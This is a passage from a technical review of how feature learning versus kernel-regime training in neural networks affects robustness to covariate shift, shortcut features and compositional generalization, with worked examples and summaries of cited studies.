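Feature learning could protect a network from a shift if it picked out the part of the input that matters. Suppose the target depends on the input only through a few directions, so that $f^*(x) = g(Ux)$, where the rows of the matrix $U$ are the relevant directions. If the trained network also depends on the input only through $Ux$, so that $f(x)=h(Ux)$, the shifted error is

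$$E_q = \int q_U(z)\,\big(h(z)-g(z)\big)^2\,dz ,$$

where $q_U$ is the density of $Ux$ under the test distribution. A shift that leaves $q_U$ unchanged cannot change the error, however much it changes the other directions.

For example, suppose the inputs have 50 independent Gaussian dimensions with variance 1, the target is $u\cdot x$ for a unit vector $u$, and there are 151 training examples with label noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$. Least squares on all 50 dimensions has an error of $\varepsilon^2\times 50/100 = 0.5\,\varepsilon^2$. If the test variance of the 49 irrelevant directions quadruples, the average ratio of test to training variance becomes $(1+49\times4)/50 = 3.94$, and the error rises to $1.97\,\varepsilon^2$. The increase comes from the small random coefficients that least squares gives to the irrelevant directions. If $u$ is known in advance and only its coefficient is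 fitted, the error is $\varepsilon^2/149$, with or without the shift.

### When the learned direction is slightly wrong

A network has to estimate $u$ from data. Suppose it finds a unit vector $v$ at an angle $\alpha$ to $u$, and $n$ fresh examples then determine the coefficient on $v\cdot x$. The best coefficient is $\cos\alpha$, which leaves out a part of the target of length $\sin\alpha$. This missing part lies partly along $u$ and partly along an irrelevant direction. If the test variance is $r_u$ along $u$ and $r$ in every other direction, the error is

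$$E_q = \sin^2\!\alpha\,\big(r_u\sin^2\!\alpha + r\cos^2\!\alpha\big) + \frac{\varepsilon^2+\sin^2\!\alpha}{n-2}\,\big(r_u\cos^2\!\alpha + r\sin^2\!\alpha\big).$$

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. With $n=151$ and $\varepsilon^2=1$, the errors are:

| Model | No shift | Irrelevant variances × 4 | Relevant variance × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on 50 dimensions | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.53 |
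| One direction, 45° off | 0.51 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| One direction, 30° off | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| One direction, 10° off | 0.037 | 0.125 | 0.060 |
| One direction, exact | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.027 |

At 10°, the model's error is less than a tenth of the least-squares error, both with no shift and when the irrelevant variances quadruple. That shift multiplies the model's error by 3.4 and the least-squares error by 3.94, so an approximately correct direction greatly reduces the error but only slightly reduces its relative sensitivity to the shift. A change in the mean can increase the error more. If the test inputs move ten standard deviations along the irrelevant direction towards which $v$ leans, the 10° model's error rises by 2.9, almost three times the target's original variance.

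The example also ignores the data needed to find $u$. By the formula for one large gradient step, a step on another 151 examples would give a direction about 39° away from $u$. The errors would then be 0.41 without a shift and 1.14 when the irrelevant variances quadruple. Least squares on all 302 examples has lower errors, 0.20 and 0.78, because specifying $u$ takes 49 numbers, and estimating them from noisy labels requires about as much data as least squares does.

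Feature learning helps more when the target is nonlinear. A quadratic function of 50 inputs has 1,275 quadratic coefficients, and a kernel that treats all directions alike must estimate them all, even if the target is just $(u\cdot x)^2$. Once a network finds $u$, it only has to learn a function of one variable. The network could also learn $u$ from other data, as in pretraining.

Learning a direction doesn't necessarily discard the others, either. In Lobo and colleagues' analysis, a gradient step in effect only stretches the inputs along the learned direction. In the linear example, this stretching has no effect on least squares, because the fitted coefficient shrinks to compensate, but it helps with a ridge. Suppose the ridge leaves every direction half learned, and a spike of 8 exactly along $u$ raises that direction's learned share to 90%. By the error formula, the spike lowers the error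 from 0.36 to 0.11 without a shift, and from 0.69 to 0.37 with one. The model still half learns the irrelevant directions, so it still fits noise with them.

When the inputs shift along the relevant direction, a good representation makes the model's error grow by a larger factor. Quadrupling the variance along $u$ raises the error of least squares by only 6%, but it quadruples the error of the model with the exact direction. That model still has far lower error here because the target is linear. With a nonlinear target, it would also have to fit $g$ over a wider range. A Gaussian coordinate with variance 1 exceeds 2.7 in absolute value about once in 150 draws, so almost no training inputs lie beyond that point. After the shift, 18% of test inputs do, and a ReLU network has to extrapolate to them.

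### Theory and experiments on two-layer networks

There is little direct evidence on whether learned features reduce the harm from a shift. No theorem seems to compare a two-layer network's error in the kernel regime with its error when it learns features, under the same covariate shift. Most of the relevant theorems are about whether a network finds the right directions, and they assume that the test data come from the training distribution.

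*Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) studies how the hidden weights converge to the space spanned by the relevant directions, meaning the input directions the target depends on, under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that a two-layer network trained one layer at a time can learn a broad class of targets with a few relevant directions from roughly $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For a single direction, *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives a training procedure that needs about $d^{s/2}$ examples, or $d$ if that is larger, where $s$ measures how hard it is to detect the direction from the labels.

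All three results assume Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. Unequal variances can make the direction harder to find. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) describes earlier work by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues in which a standard gradient method fails on such inputs, while a version that corrects for the input covariance succeeds. The equal-variance assumption also means the results overlap little with Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory, which uses differences in training variance to tell hard shifts from easy ones.

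*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about learned features under a shift that counts against the irrelevant-direction argument. The inputs are sums of perpendicular features. The core features carry the sign of the label, while the background features have random positive strengths that are independent of the label. The shift only makes the background strengths negative. A two-layer ReLU network trained by SGD reaches a loss near zero on the training distribution, but its loss on the shifted data does not become small.

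This happens because each hidden unit comes to respond almost entirely to one class. Gradient updates raise the unit's weight on a background feature when an example from that class activates it, and lower the weight when an example from the other class does. These effects cancel in a linear network, where every unit is active on every example, but a ReLU unit is rarely active on the other class, so its background weights grow. Suppose the core features and the background each contribute 1 to a unit's input. If the background contribution changes to −1, the input falls to zero and the unit switches off, which removes the core signal too.

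Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens even with weight decay, and that linear networks avoid it. The main term in the gradient is proportional to the average strength of the background feature, so it would vanish for the zero-mean inputs that most of the favourable theorems assume. They did not compare the network with its NTK, which might do better or worse under the same shift.

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, compared feature learning with the kernel regime in a small experiment. The inputs were the sines and cosines of two angles, and the label was 1 if exactly one of the sines was positive, so the cosines were irrelevant. They left a square patch of angle pairs out of the training data and trained networks with 100 hidden units. Networks with small initial weights, which learn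 features, classified the missing patch correctly, but networks in the kernel regime did not.

The feature-learning networks had almost no weight on the cosines. Since $\theta$ and $\pi-\theta$ have the same sine, these networks give nearly the same output for both angles. They can therefore correctly classify an input missing from the training data if the data contain another input with the same sines. The density ratio is then undefined for the full input but defined for its sines, which are the part that matters for classification.

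Training may not have removed the weights on the cosines. Brandon and colleagues analysed a linear network on a related task and found that the weights on the sines grew while those on the cosines stayed at their initial values. The cosines have little effect on the network's output only because those values are small. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) covers an extreme case, in which the training inputs don't vary in some directions. Each weight update is a combination of training inputs, so without weight decay the weights in those directions never change. The paper proves that the trained network's output can be very sensitive to movement in these directions, especially when they make up a large share of the input space. Feature learning therefore doesn't necessarily protect against a shift into directions that were absent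 from training.

### Same-different judgements on new symbols

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, varied the degree of feature learning continuously. They trained two-layer ReLU networks without biases to judge whether two symbols are the same. Each symbol is a random Gaussian vector with $d$ coordinates, and each input is two symbols side by side. The training pairs are drawn from a fixed set of $L$ symbols, and every test pair uses new symbols.

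A parameter $\gamma$ controls the degree of feature learning. The network's output is divided by $\gamma$, and the learning rate is scaled to match. At $\gamma=1$ the scaling is μP. As $\gamma$ tends to zero, the network approaches its NTK. Tong and Pehlevan used $\gamma=10^{-5}$ for the kernel regime.

Four hidden units are enough to express a solution. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two symbols and $v$ is any fixed vector, they can compute

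$$f = |v\cdot(z_1+z_2)| - \rho\,|v\cdot(z_1-z_2)| .$$

For identical symbols, the second term is zero, so the output is positive whatever the symbol is. For different symbols, the two absolute values have the same distribution, so the output is usually negative if $\rho$ is large. The probability of a correct answer for different symbols is $(2/\pi)\arctan\rho$, which is 50% for $\rho=1$ and 94% for $\rho=10$. A wide network needs a much smaller $\rho$ because it can average out the chance variation over many vectors $v$. The feature-learning networks developed this structure, with a $\rho$ of about 1.6.

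Tong and Pehlevan estimated the accuracy of these networks on new symbols as

$$\frac12+\frac12\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(L^2-L)}{13(\pi-2)}}\right)$$

for $L\ge3$. This is 91% with three training symbols and 97% with five. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations agree closely with it. The input dimension does not appear in the formula, and changing it made no difference to the measured accuracy.

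A fixed kernel cannot develop these units, but it can use a statistical difference between the two kinds of pair. On average, the squared inner product between a new pair of identical symbols and a training pair is twice as large when the training pair's symbols are also identical as when they differ. Both averages are of order $1/d$, so each training example provides little information. Tong and Pehlevan proved that the NTK's test error is at most of order $e^{-L/d^2}$, so a number of symbols proportional to $d^2$ is enough. This is an upper bound, but the number needed grew similarly in simulations, and networks in the kernel regime often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols. At a fixed number of symbols, their accuracy fell as $d$ increased.

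The large difference in sample size is convincing, but it is unclear how much it tells us about covariate shift. The test pairs lie outside the finite set of training pairs, but training and test symbols come from the same Gaussian distribution, so one could also treat the experiment as ordinary generalization with $L$ as the sample size. Tong and Pehlevan did not test symbols from a different distribution. They reported each network's best test accuracy at any point in training, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic. The target depends on all $d$ coordinates of $z_1-z_2$, so the networks succeeded by ignoring which symbols they were comparing, not by finding a few relevant directions.

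The trend mostly held for images. In one task, networks compared patterns of black and white pixels, and in another they compared shapes made of five squares, which could be rotated. In both, networks with more feature learning needed fewer training patterns or shapes to judge new ones. They were also less sensitive to image size, though their accuracy on the shapes fell somewhat in larger images. A third task was to decide whether two photographs from CIFAR-100 belonged to the same class. The test classes were absent from training, and the networks took their inputs from a pretrained image network. More feature learning helped up to a point, but the networks with the most did worst, perhaps because they overfitted the limited training data.

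Chou and colleagues found a similar limit in deep image networks trained on CIFAR-10. As they increased feature learning, accuracy rose on both the original test images and corrupted versions of them. They then fitted a new output layer to classify CIFAR-100 images from the same features. Its accuracy rose at first but fell sharply when feature learning was very strong. This second test changes the task as well as the inputs, so it isn't covariate shift, but it does show that features suited to one set of labels may lose information needed to predict another.

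A model can perform well on new tasks without learning features. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies models that receive several input-label pairs from a regression task and must predict the label of one more input. A random-feature model generalized to new tasks after training on only four, because one of its kernel modes already approximates a general solution. The approximation was imperfect, partly because each task supplied a limited number of examples. No such kernel mode was available for same-different judgements.

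### When one part of the input shifts more than another

In the argument about irrelevant directions, each direction is either relevant or irrelevant. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) studied inputs with two parts that both matter, where one has a simpler effect on the label, in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*. The target is $g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$, and the model is the sum of a function from a simple class and one from a complex class, fitted by minimizing squared training loss. They call the shift heterogeneous when the distribution of one part changes more than that of the other.

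Let $B_{12}$ be the largest density ratio for the whole input and $B_2$ the largest for $x_2$ alone. The standard bound on the shifted error is $B_{12}E_p$. Simchowitz and colleagues replaced it with

$$E_q \le 2\,\big(B_{12}\,E_1 + B_2\,E_p\big),$$

where $E_1$ is the matched error in the simple part, excluding any error that the complex part can compensate for. This helps because $E_1$ can be much smaller than $E_p$. The difficulty of learning $g_2$ affects $E_1$ only through the square of an error rate.

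Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the simple part has four parameters, and the complex part's error falls like $n^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $E_p$ is about 0.01 and $E_1$ about 0.0005. If $B_{12}=100$ and $B_2=2$, the standard bound is 1 and the new bound is 0.14. If $g_1$ is linear, a ratio of variances can replace $B_{12}$. This helps a lot in the 50-dimensional example, where quadrupling the irrelevant variances makes the density ratio unbounded but the variance ratio only 4.

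The theorem requires the complex class to be flexible enough to absorb the average error of the simple part at each value of $x_2$. This holds, for example, if the two parts are independent and the complex class allows any added constant. An irrelevant input corresponds to $g_1=0$, but the bound depends on how complicated a function of $x_1$ the model could fit, not on how simple the true function is. The theorem therefore gives little protection to a model that can fit complicated functions of an irrelevant input. Feature learning might restrict the functions that a network fits in practice, but the theorem treats the two classes as fixed and doesn't account for how training finds the solution.

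Simchowitz and colleagues also tested the idea on neural networks. They called one input feature simpler than another if, without any shift, a network generalized better on a prediction task involving it. In synthetic regression, the error rose less when the simpler feature shifted, even for networks not restricted to sums. In a simulation of a robotic arm pushing an object, widening the range of the object's mass, the simpler feature, reduced the success rate less than widening the range of the arm's joint damping, the more complex one.

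In Waterbirds, the background was the simpler feature, and accuracy at naming the type of bird fell less when the proportions of backgrounds changed than when the proportions of bird types did. But changing the proportions of bird types also changes how often each label occurs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feature's simplicity.

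## When learned features increase the harm from a shift

Photographs of waterbirds usually have water in the background, so a classifier can do well on them by recognizing either the bird or the water. If it relies on the water, it may fail on a duck walking across grass. The bird is the core feature, which defines the label, and the water is a shortcut, which predicts the label only through a spurious correlation in the training data. Networks tend to learn the simplest features that fit the training data and neglect harder ones, which is called simplicity bias. If the simplest feature is a shortcut, feature learning can increase the harm from a shift by concentrating the network on that shortcut.

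Breaking the correlation is a covariate shift if the label depends only on the core feature and the rule relating them is the same in training and in use. The shift then changes how often each background appears with each bird, but not the correct label of any photograph.

The labelling rule does change if the shortcut carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. Suppose two classes are equally common, the bird's visible shape matches the label in 90% of training photographs, and the background matches it in 95%, with independent errors. When shape and background disagree in training, the background is right 68% of the time. If backgrounds in deployment are unrelated to the label, the shape is right 90% of the time whatever the background, so $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$. The best possible classifier for the training data would then make more errors than one that used shape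 alone.

If both features match the label in every training example, inputs on which they disagree have zero training density. The training data then cannot show which feature defines the label, so the designer decides which one to call the core feature.

### Shortcuts in ridge regression

A model with a fixed kernel, such as linear ridge regression, can also rely on a shortcut. Suppose a core coordinate and a shortcut coordinate each have variance 1, their correlation in training is 0.8, and the target equals the core coordinate. The training variance is 1.8 along the direction in which the two coordinates agree and 0.2 along the direction in which they differ. With an effective ridge of 0.2, the average fit leaves 10% of the target unlearned along the first direction and 50% along the second. Its weights are therefore 0.7 on the core coordinate and 0.2 on the shortcut, instead of 1 and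 0.

The bias is 0.034 if the correlation stays at 0.8, 0.13 if it disappears and 0.226 if it reverses. Breaking the correlation is a hard shift in Tripuraneni and colleagues' terms, because it moves test variance from a strong direction to a weak one.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, derived the general version for Gaussian inputs. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they combine the shortcut part of one input with the core part of an unrelated input. They then calculate the covariance between the model's output for this combination and the first input's label. When the number of examples and the dimension are both large and in proportion, this covariance is close to

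$$\mathcal C = \theta^{*\top}\,\Sigma\,(\Sigma+cI)^{-1}\,P\,\Sigma\,\theta^{*}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the vector of the target's weights, which are zero on the shortcut coordinates. $\Sigma$ is the training covariance, $c$ is the effective ridge, and $P$ keeps only the shortcut coordinates. In the example above, $\mathcal C$ is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$.

With no ridge and more examples than coordinates, least squares is unbiased and $\mathcal C$ averages zero. Adding a ridge raises $\mathcal C$ at first, but a very large ridge brings it back towards zero by shrinking the whole output. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough examples per dimension and uncorrelated core coordinates of equal variance, $\mathcal C$ is still rising at the ridge that gives the lowest matched error. Tuning the ridge on matched data therefore selects a model that uses the shortcut, which lowers the error as long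 as the correlation lasts.

In their theory, a shortcut can be "simple" in the sense that much of its variance lies along a few directions. This makes it easy to learn, because an upper bound on $\mathcal C$ rises with the largest eigenvalue of the shortcut's covariance matrix. They tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, treating the background as the shortcut. Evening out the background's variance across directions reduced the model's reliance on it.

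The effect persists in very wide random-feature models because they still act like linear regression with a larger ridge, as in Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory. Bombari and Mondelli proved this equivalence for individual predictions, even at inputs from a shifted distribution. When the random-feature model has zero ridge and the loss is averaged over examples, the equivalent linear regression multiplies the squared weights by a ridge of $\omega D/n$. Here $D$ is the input dimension and $\omega$ is the earlier theory's measure of the units' nonlinearity. In a simulation with $D=800$ and $n=2{,}000$, the model clearly relied on the shortcut when it used tanh units, which had an $\omega$ of about 0.1, but showed almost no reliance when it used units with an $\omega$ of about 0.01. The proof covers only odd activation functions, but two-layer ReLU networks trained on coloured digits and on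 the boats and trucks also relied on shortcuts when the penalty was close to zero.

### Availability and gradient starvation

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and Fel (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They varied both properties in synthetic datasets with two features to measure how far models over-rely on the more available but less predictive feature. They found the results consistent with an account based on the NTK.

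Availability has a natural definition in the kernel regime because networks learn modes with large eigenvalues first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) defines it as the alignment between the labels a feature would assign and the empirical NTK. According to its theory for linear networks, the top modes also have more influence after training converges. Kernel models can show a related shortcut bias in compositional tasks, where test inputs combine familiar parts in new ways.

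Cross-entropy adds another mechanism, gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. An example with margin $z$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1/(1+e^z)$, which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If one feature quickly gives an example a large margin, that example contributes almost nothing to learning its other features.

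*Gradient Starvation* (2020) trains a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in the plane. At first, no straight line separates the classes, and the network uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly makes the horizontal coordinate enough to separate the classes, and the network then ignores the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not change this. This effect, called gradient starvation, does not require feature learning, and Bombari and Mondelli note that earlier work analysed it using the NTK.

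Feature learning can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut, as a small example shows. The label is $y=\pm1$, the shortcut is $x_1=3y$, the core feature is $x_2=y$, and we fit $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ by gradient descent on squared loss. Starting from zero, the weights grow in the ratio 3:1, so the shortcut provides 90% of the output. In a second model, we set $w_i=u_i^2/2$ and train the $u_i$, with both weights starting at 0.001. Each weight now grows in proportion to its current size, so the larger one pulls further ahead, and the shortcut eventually provides 99.3% of the output. In the linearization of this second model, the shortcut still provides only about 90%.

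If the shortcut points the wrong way when the model is used, the output has the wrong sign in both cases, but its magnitude is larger with feature learning (0.99) than in the kernel regime (0.8).

### Linearized and ordinary training compared

*Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) compared the regimes on real images with a spurious feature that is easy to learn. The experiment replaced the network's output $f$ with $f_0+\alpha(f-f_0)$, where $f_0$ is the output at initialization, and divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. With this change, $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary training, $\alpha=100$ nearly linearizes the network, and $\alpha=0.5$ strengthens feature learning.

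One task was to recognize blond hair in 20,000 photographs from CelebA, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. The other used Waterbirds, with 4,795 training images and a pretrained network. In both, the photograph shows the feature that defines the label, so changing the group proportions is close to a pure covariate shift. George and colleagues measured accuracy on balanced sets with 180 images in each of four groups, such as blond men and blond women.

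In the first phase of training, the linearized network was more accurate on the balanced test images. When the networks had equal accuracy on images where the spurious feature agreed with the label, the linearized network was still more accurate on images where the two disagreed, so its advantage was not just a result of learning at a different speed. Later in training the differences mostly disappeared, and on Waterbirds the networks that learned features finished slightly ahead. The experiment therefore shows that feature learning can increase reliance on a shortcut for part of training, but not that the increase lasts.

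This matters for early stopping, which can end training while the network still relies on the shortcut. Consistent with this, Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped Waterbirds model had very poor worst-group accuracy, which reweighting remedied.

George and colleagues also solved a simple model with squared weights, as in the calculation above, but with one weight for each principal direction of the training inputs. With equal starting weights, linearized training learns each direction at a rate proportional to the inputs' variance along it. In ordinary training from small weights, the rate depends on how strongly the direction correlates with the labels, so if most examples share a shortcut, ordinary training fits that majority first. In this model, both kinds of training eventually reach the same solution and differ only in the order in which they learn the directions.

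Fitting easy examples first can also be useful. When George and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the ordinary network spent more of its training on the correctly labeled images than the linearized network did before memorizing the others. It also reached a lower test loss.

### Dependence on a few directions

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias without naming the features in advance. A model has it if some small set of input directions meets two conditions. First, replacing the part of an input outside these directions with the same part of another input barely changes the model's output. Second, a separate model trained only on the part outside these directions can still classify accurately.

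They proved that networks can have this bias in both regimes, but the result for feature learning is much more general. It assumes that the input coordinates are independent given the label. A threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes with a margin of at least 1, and at least one other coordinate also separates them perfectly, but only with a nonlinear rule. If training with cross-entropy converges in the mean-field limit, then under some technical conditions the final function is equivalent to two ReLU units that depend only on the first coordinate, no matter how many other coordinates could have helped predict the label.

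Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem about the NTK on one dataset. The first coordinate is $\pm\gamma$, depending on the class, and each of the others is $\pm1$ in one class and 0 in the other. If the dimension $d$ is large and $\gamma$ lies between 7 and a small multiple of $\sqrt d$, replacing the other coordinates of a training input with those of any other training input doesn't change the class that the maximum-margin kernel classifier predicts. The theorem covers only the predicted class, so the classifier's output may still depend on those coordinates.

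In the experiments, a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet turned each image into 2,048 numbers. A network with 100 hidden units, initialized in either the feature-learning or the kernel regime, then classified these. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and MNIST-CIFAR pairs a handwritten 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Each cell below lists the figure for the feature-learning initialization first and the kernel-regime one second.

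| | Directions kept | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the rest replaced (%) | Change in output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 / 1 | 93.1 / 92.8 | 89.9 / 90.1 | 29 / 37 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 / 15 | 79.5 / 80.0 | 75.9 / 68.3 | 34 / 56 |
| Waterbirds | 3 / 6 | 91.9 / 90.5 | 91.5 / 89.7 | 25 / 37 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 / 2 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 94.2 / 99.5 | 39 / 25 |

Both kinds of network depend mainly on a few of the 2,048 directions. On the first three datasets, this dependence is somewhat stronger with feature learning, since replacing the other directions changes the output less even though no more directions are kept. On MNIST-CIFAR, the dependence is weaker with feature learning.

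The comparison isn't quite even, because Morwani and colleagues found the directions differently in the two regimes. With feature learning, they took the top singular directions of the hidden weights. The kernel-regime weights had no such low-dimensional structure, so the researchers searched for directions that preserved the network's predictions. A network with only 100 hidden units may also be far from its infinite-width kernel, even with the kernel-regime initialization.

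Morwani and colleagues then removed the first network's main directions from the inputs and trained a second network on the result. On Waterbirds, when two networks were trained in the usual way, the less accurate one also made 97% of the more accurate one's errors. When the second network was trained with the directions removed, this overlap fell to 85%. Averaging the outputs of this pair was also more robust to Gaussian noise than averaging those of two ordinary networks.

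### Useful features that training discards

A network can also be vulnerable to a shift because it lacks a feature that would have been redundant in training. If two features predict the training labels equally well, having both may barely improve accuracy before a shift, but only one may still work afterward. Zhang and Bottou (2022) argue in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* that nothing in a single training run favors accumulating such features. A network with a fixed kernel cannot lose features during training, but its initial features may not include the ones that work after the shift.

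Weight decay tends to remove redundant features. Zhang and Bottou tested its effect by training a network on CIFAR-10, then fitting a new output layer to classify CIFAR-100 images from the network's features. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%.

Their main experiment compares one large network with an ensemble of narrower ones. They trained copies of ResNet-50 separately on ImageNet, with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and joined the copies' final features into one representation. They then fitted a new output layer for iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species.

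| Network trained on ImageNet | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | iNaturalist accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 |

The wide network and the four separate ones have the same number of final features and almost the same ImageNet accuracy. On iNaturalist, the separate networks score eight points higher with a quarter of the parameters. Training the four networks jointly loses much of this advantage. One of them then accounts for nearly all of the performance, and their individual ImageNet accuracies differ by as much as 73 percentage points.

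Another experiment suggests that training finds some of the missing features and then drops them. Zhang and Bottou combined five snapshots from a single training run with a large learning rate. On tasks with very few labeled examples, the combined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks together, and much better than the best single snapshot.

Most of these tests also change the labels to be predicted, so they do not test covariate shift. The closest is Camelyon17, where only the hospital changes. With hyperparameters tuned on the training hospitals, accuracy was 66.6% starting from a single network's representation, 75.0% from five combined representations and 76.5% from twenty. The standard deviation across repeated runs fell from 9.8 to 0.5 points. Combining networks averages out some randomness whether or not the features are richer, so the higher mean is better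 evidence of richer features than the smaller spread is.

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to make the networks in an ensemble differ more than they would from random seeds alone. The first experiment used MNIST-CIFAR images and a four-layer fully connected network. After ordinary training, swapping the digits 0 and 1 reversed nearly all the predictions, while swapping cars and trucks had almost no effect. Yunis then trained the network repeatedly from new random weights. After each round, Yunis recorded the top three input-side singular directions of every weight matrix and prevented later rounds from using them.

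In later rounds, the networks relied on the cars and trucks, and exchanging these caused errors on more than 70% of images. Validation error also rose, because the remaining features were harder to learn. The method therefore forces a network to find other features but does not ensure they are as useful.

On larger image networks, Yunis reproduced Zhang and Bottou's finding that an ensemble with different random seeds transfers much better than one large network. Blocking singular directions gave no further improvement, but training the networks to have dissimilar representations, as measured by centred kernel alignment, improved transfer substantially. In language modelling, neither this method nor several alternatives outperformed an ensemble with different random seeds on shifted text.

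### Small worst-case perturbations

Sensitivity to small worst-case perturbations is a separate question from covariate shift, because an attacker uses knowledge of the model to choose each perturbation, while shifted inputs come from a distribution that does not depend on the model. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compared regimes for quadratic targets and unlimited data, measuring sensitivity by the average squared slope of the output with respect to the input. For fully trained networks with quadratic units, error and sensitivity, each relative to its natural scale for the target, add up to 1, so a more accurate network is also more sensitive. The same holds for random-feature models in the large-width limit, and for the NTK if the target weights all directions equally. Keeping the random initial output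 of a lazily trained network increases its sensitivity but not its test error. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that random-feature and NTK models can differ sharply when they fit finite, noisy data exactly. For a broad class of activation functions, the sensitivity of random-feature models grows at least like $n^{1/6}$, however wide they are. For an NTK model whose activation function is even (the same at $z$ and $-z$), sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{nd/P}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $P$ is the number of parameters, so the model is robust when $P$ is much larger than $nd$. This guarantee does not cover ReLU networks, and neither paper establishes whether feature learning makes a network more or less robust on finite, noisy data.

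## Kernel predictions tested on image networks

Canatar and colleagues' error formula matched networks trained on handwritten 8s and 9s, but those networks used the scaling that suppresses feature learning, so ordinary image networks are a harder test. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out how a kernel model behaves on new combinations of familiar parts. They then trained convolutional networks, residual networks (ResNets) and Vision Transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on tasks of the same form.

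In one task, each class of image has a hidden number, and the network receives two images joined together and must output the sum of their numbers. Some pairs of classes appear only in the test. The same rule labels every pair, so this is a covariate shift, and it is extreme because those pairs have zero probability in training. A model that handles the two images separately could still give the right answer, because each class appears in training paired with other classes. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization.

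### One value for each part

Suppose the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, with value $k_0$ for none, $k_1$ for one and $k_2$ for both. The kernels of an infinitely wide fully connected network, including the NTK, have this property if each possible part has its own input coordinate, set to 1 when the part is present and 0 otherwise. The inner product of two inputs is then the number of parts they share, and the kernel depends only on that number.

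A kernel prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, with coefficients $c_i$. If the pair $(u,v)$ is not in the training set, every training input shares at most one part with it, so

$$\hat f(u,v) = k_0\sum_i c_i \;+\; (k_1-k_0)\sum_{i:\,u_i=u} c_i \;+\; (k_1-k_0)\sum_{i:\,v_i=v} c_i .$$

The first term is a constant, the second depends only on $u$ and the third only on $v$. For a new pair, the model therefore assigns a value to each part and adds the values up, whatever the training labels were. A training pair has one more term, $(k_2-2k_1+k_0)$ times that pair's own coefficient, which lets the model fit any label, so one can't detect the additive restriction from the training error.

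Lippl and Stachenfeld proved the general version. With three or more parts, the model adds up a value for each part and each combination of parts that occurred together in training.

### Compressed sums

Adding values is the right method for the sum task, but the kernel model gets the values wrong. The salience of a single part is

$$S = \frac{k_1-k_0}{k_2-k_0},$$

which lies between 0 and ½ for these networks. The remaining salience, $1-2S$, belongs to the pair as a unit.

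Let the hidden numbers average zero, and let the training set contain every pair that includes at least one of $p$ chosen numbers, which also average zero. Any other number $v$ has then appeared with $p$ partners. The ridgeless fit splits $v$ into a shared value $g$, which it uses with every partner, and a correction of $v-g$ memorized separately for each of the $p$ training pairs. (The partners' own contributions cancel in the average.) The shared value adds $g^2/S$ to the squared kernel norm, and the corrections add $p(v-g)^2/(1-2S)$. Minimizing the total gives $g=mv$, where

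$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}.$$

A new pair has no memorized correction, so the prediction is $m$ times the true sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. With $S=0.4$, $m$ is $0.4/0.6=0.67$ when $p=1$ and $1.6/1.8=0.89$ when $p=4$. For a new pair with hidden numbers 1 and 2, the true sum is 3, but the model would predict 2.0 when $p=1$ and 2.67 when $p=4$.

The two kernels of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases have different saliences, so they compress the sums by different amounts:

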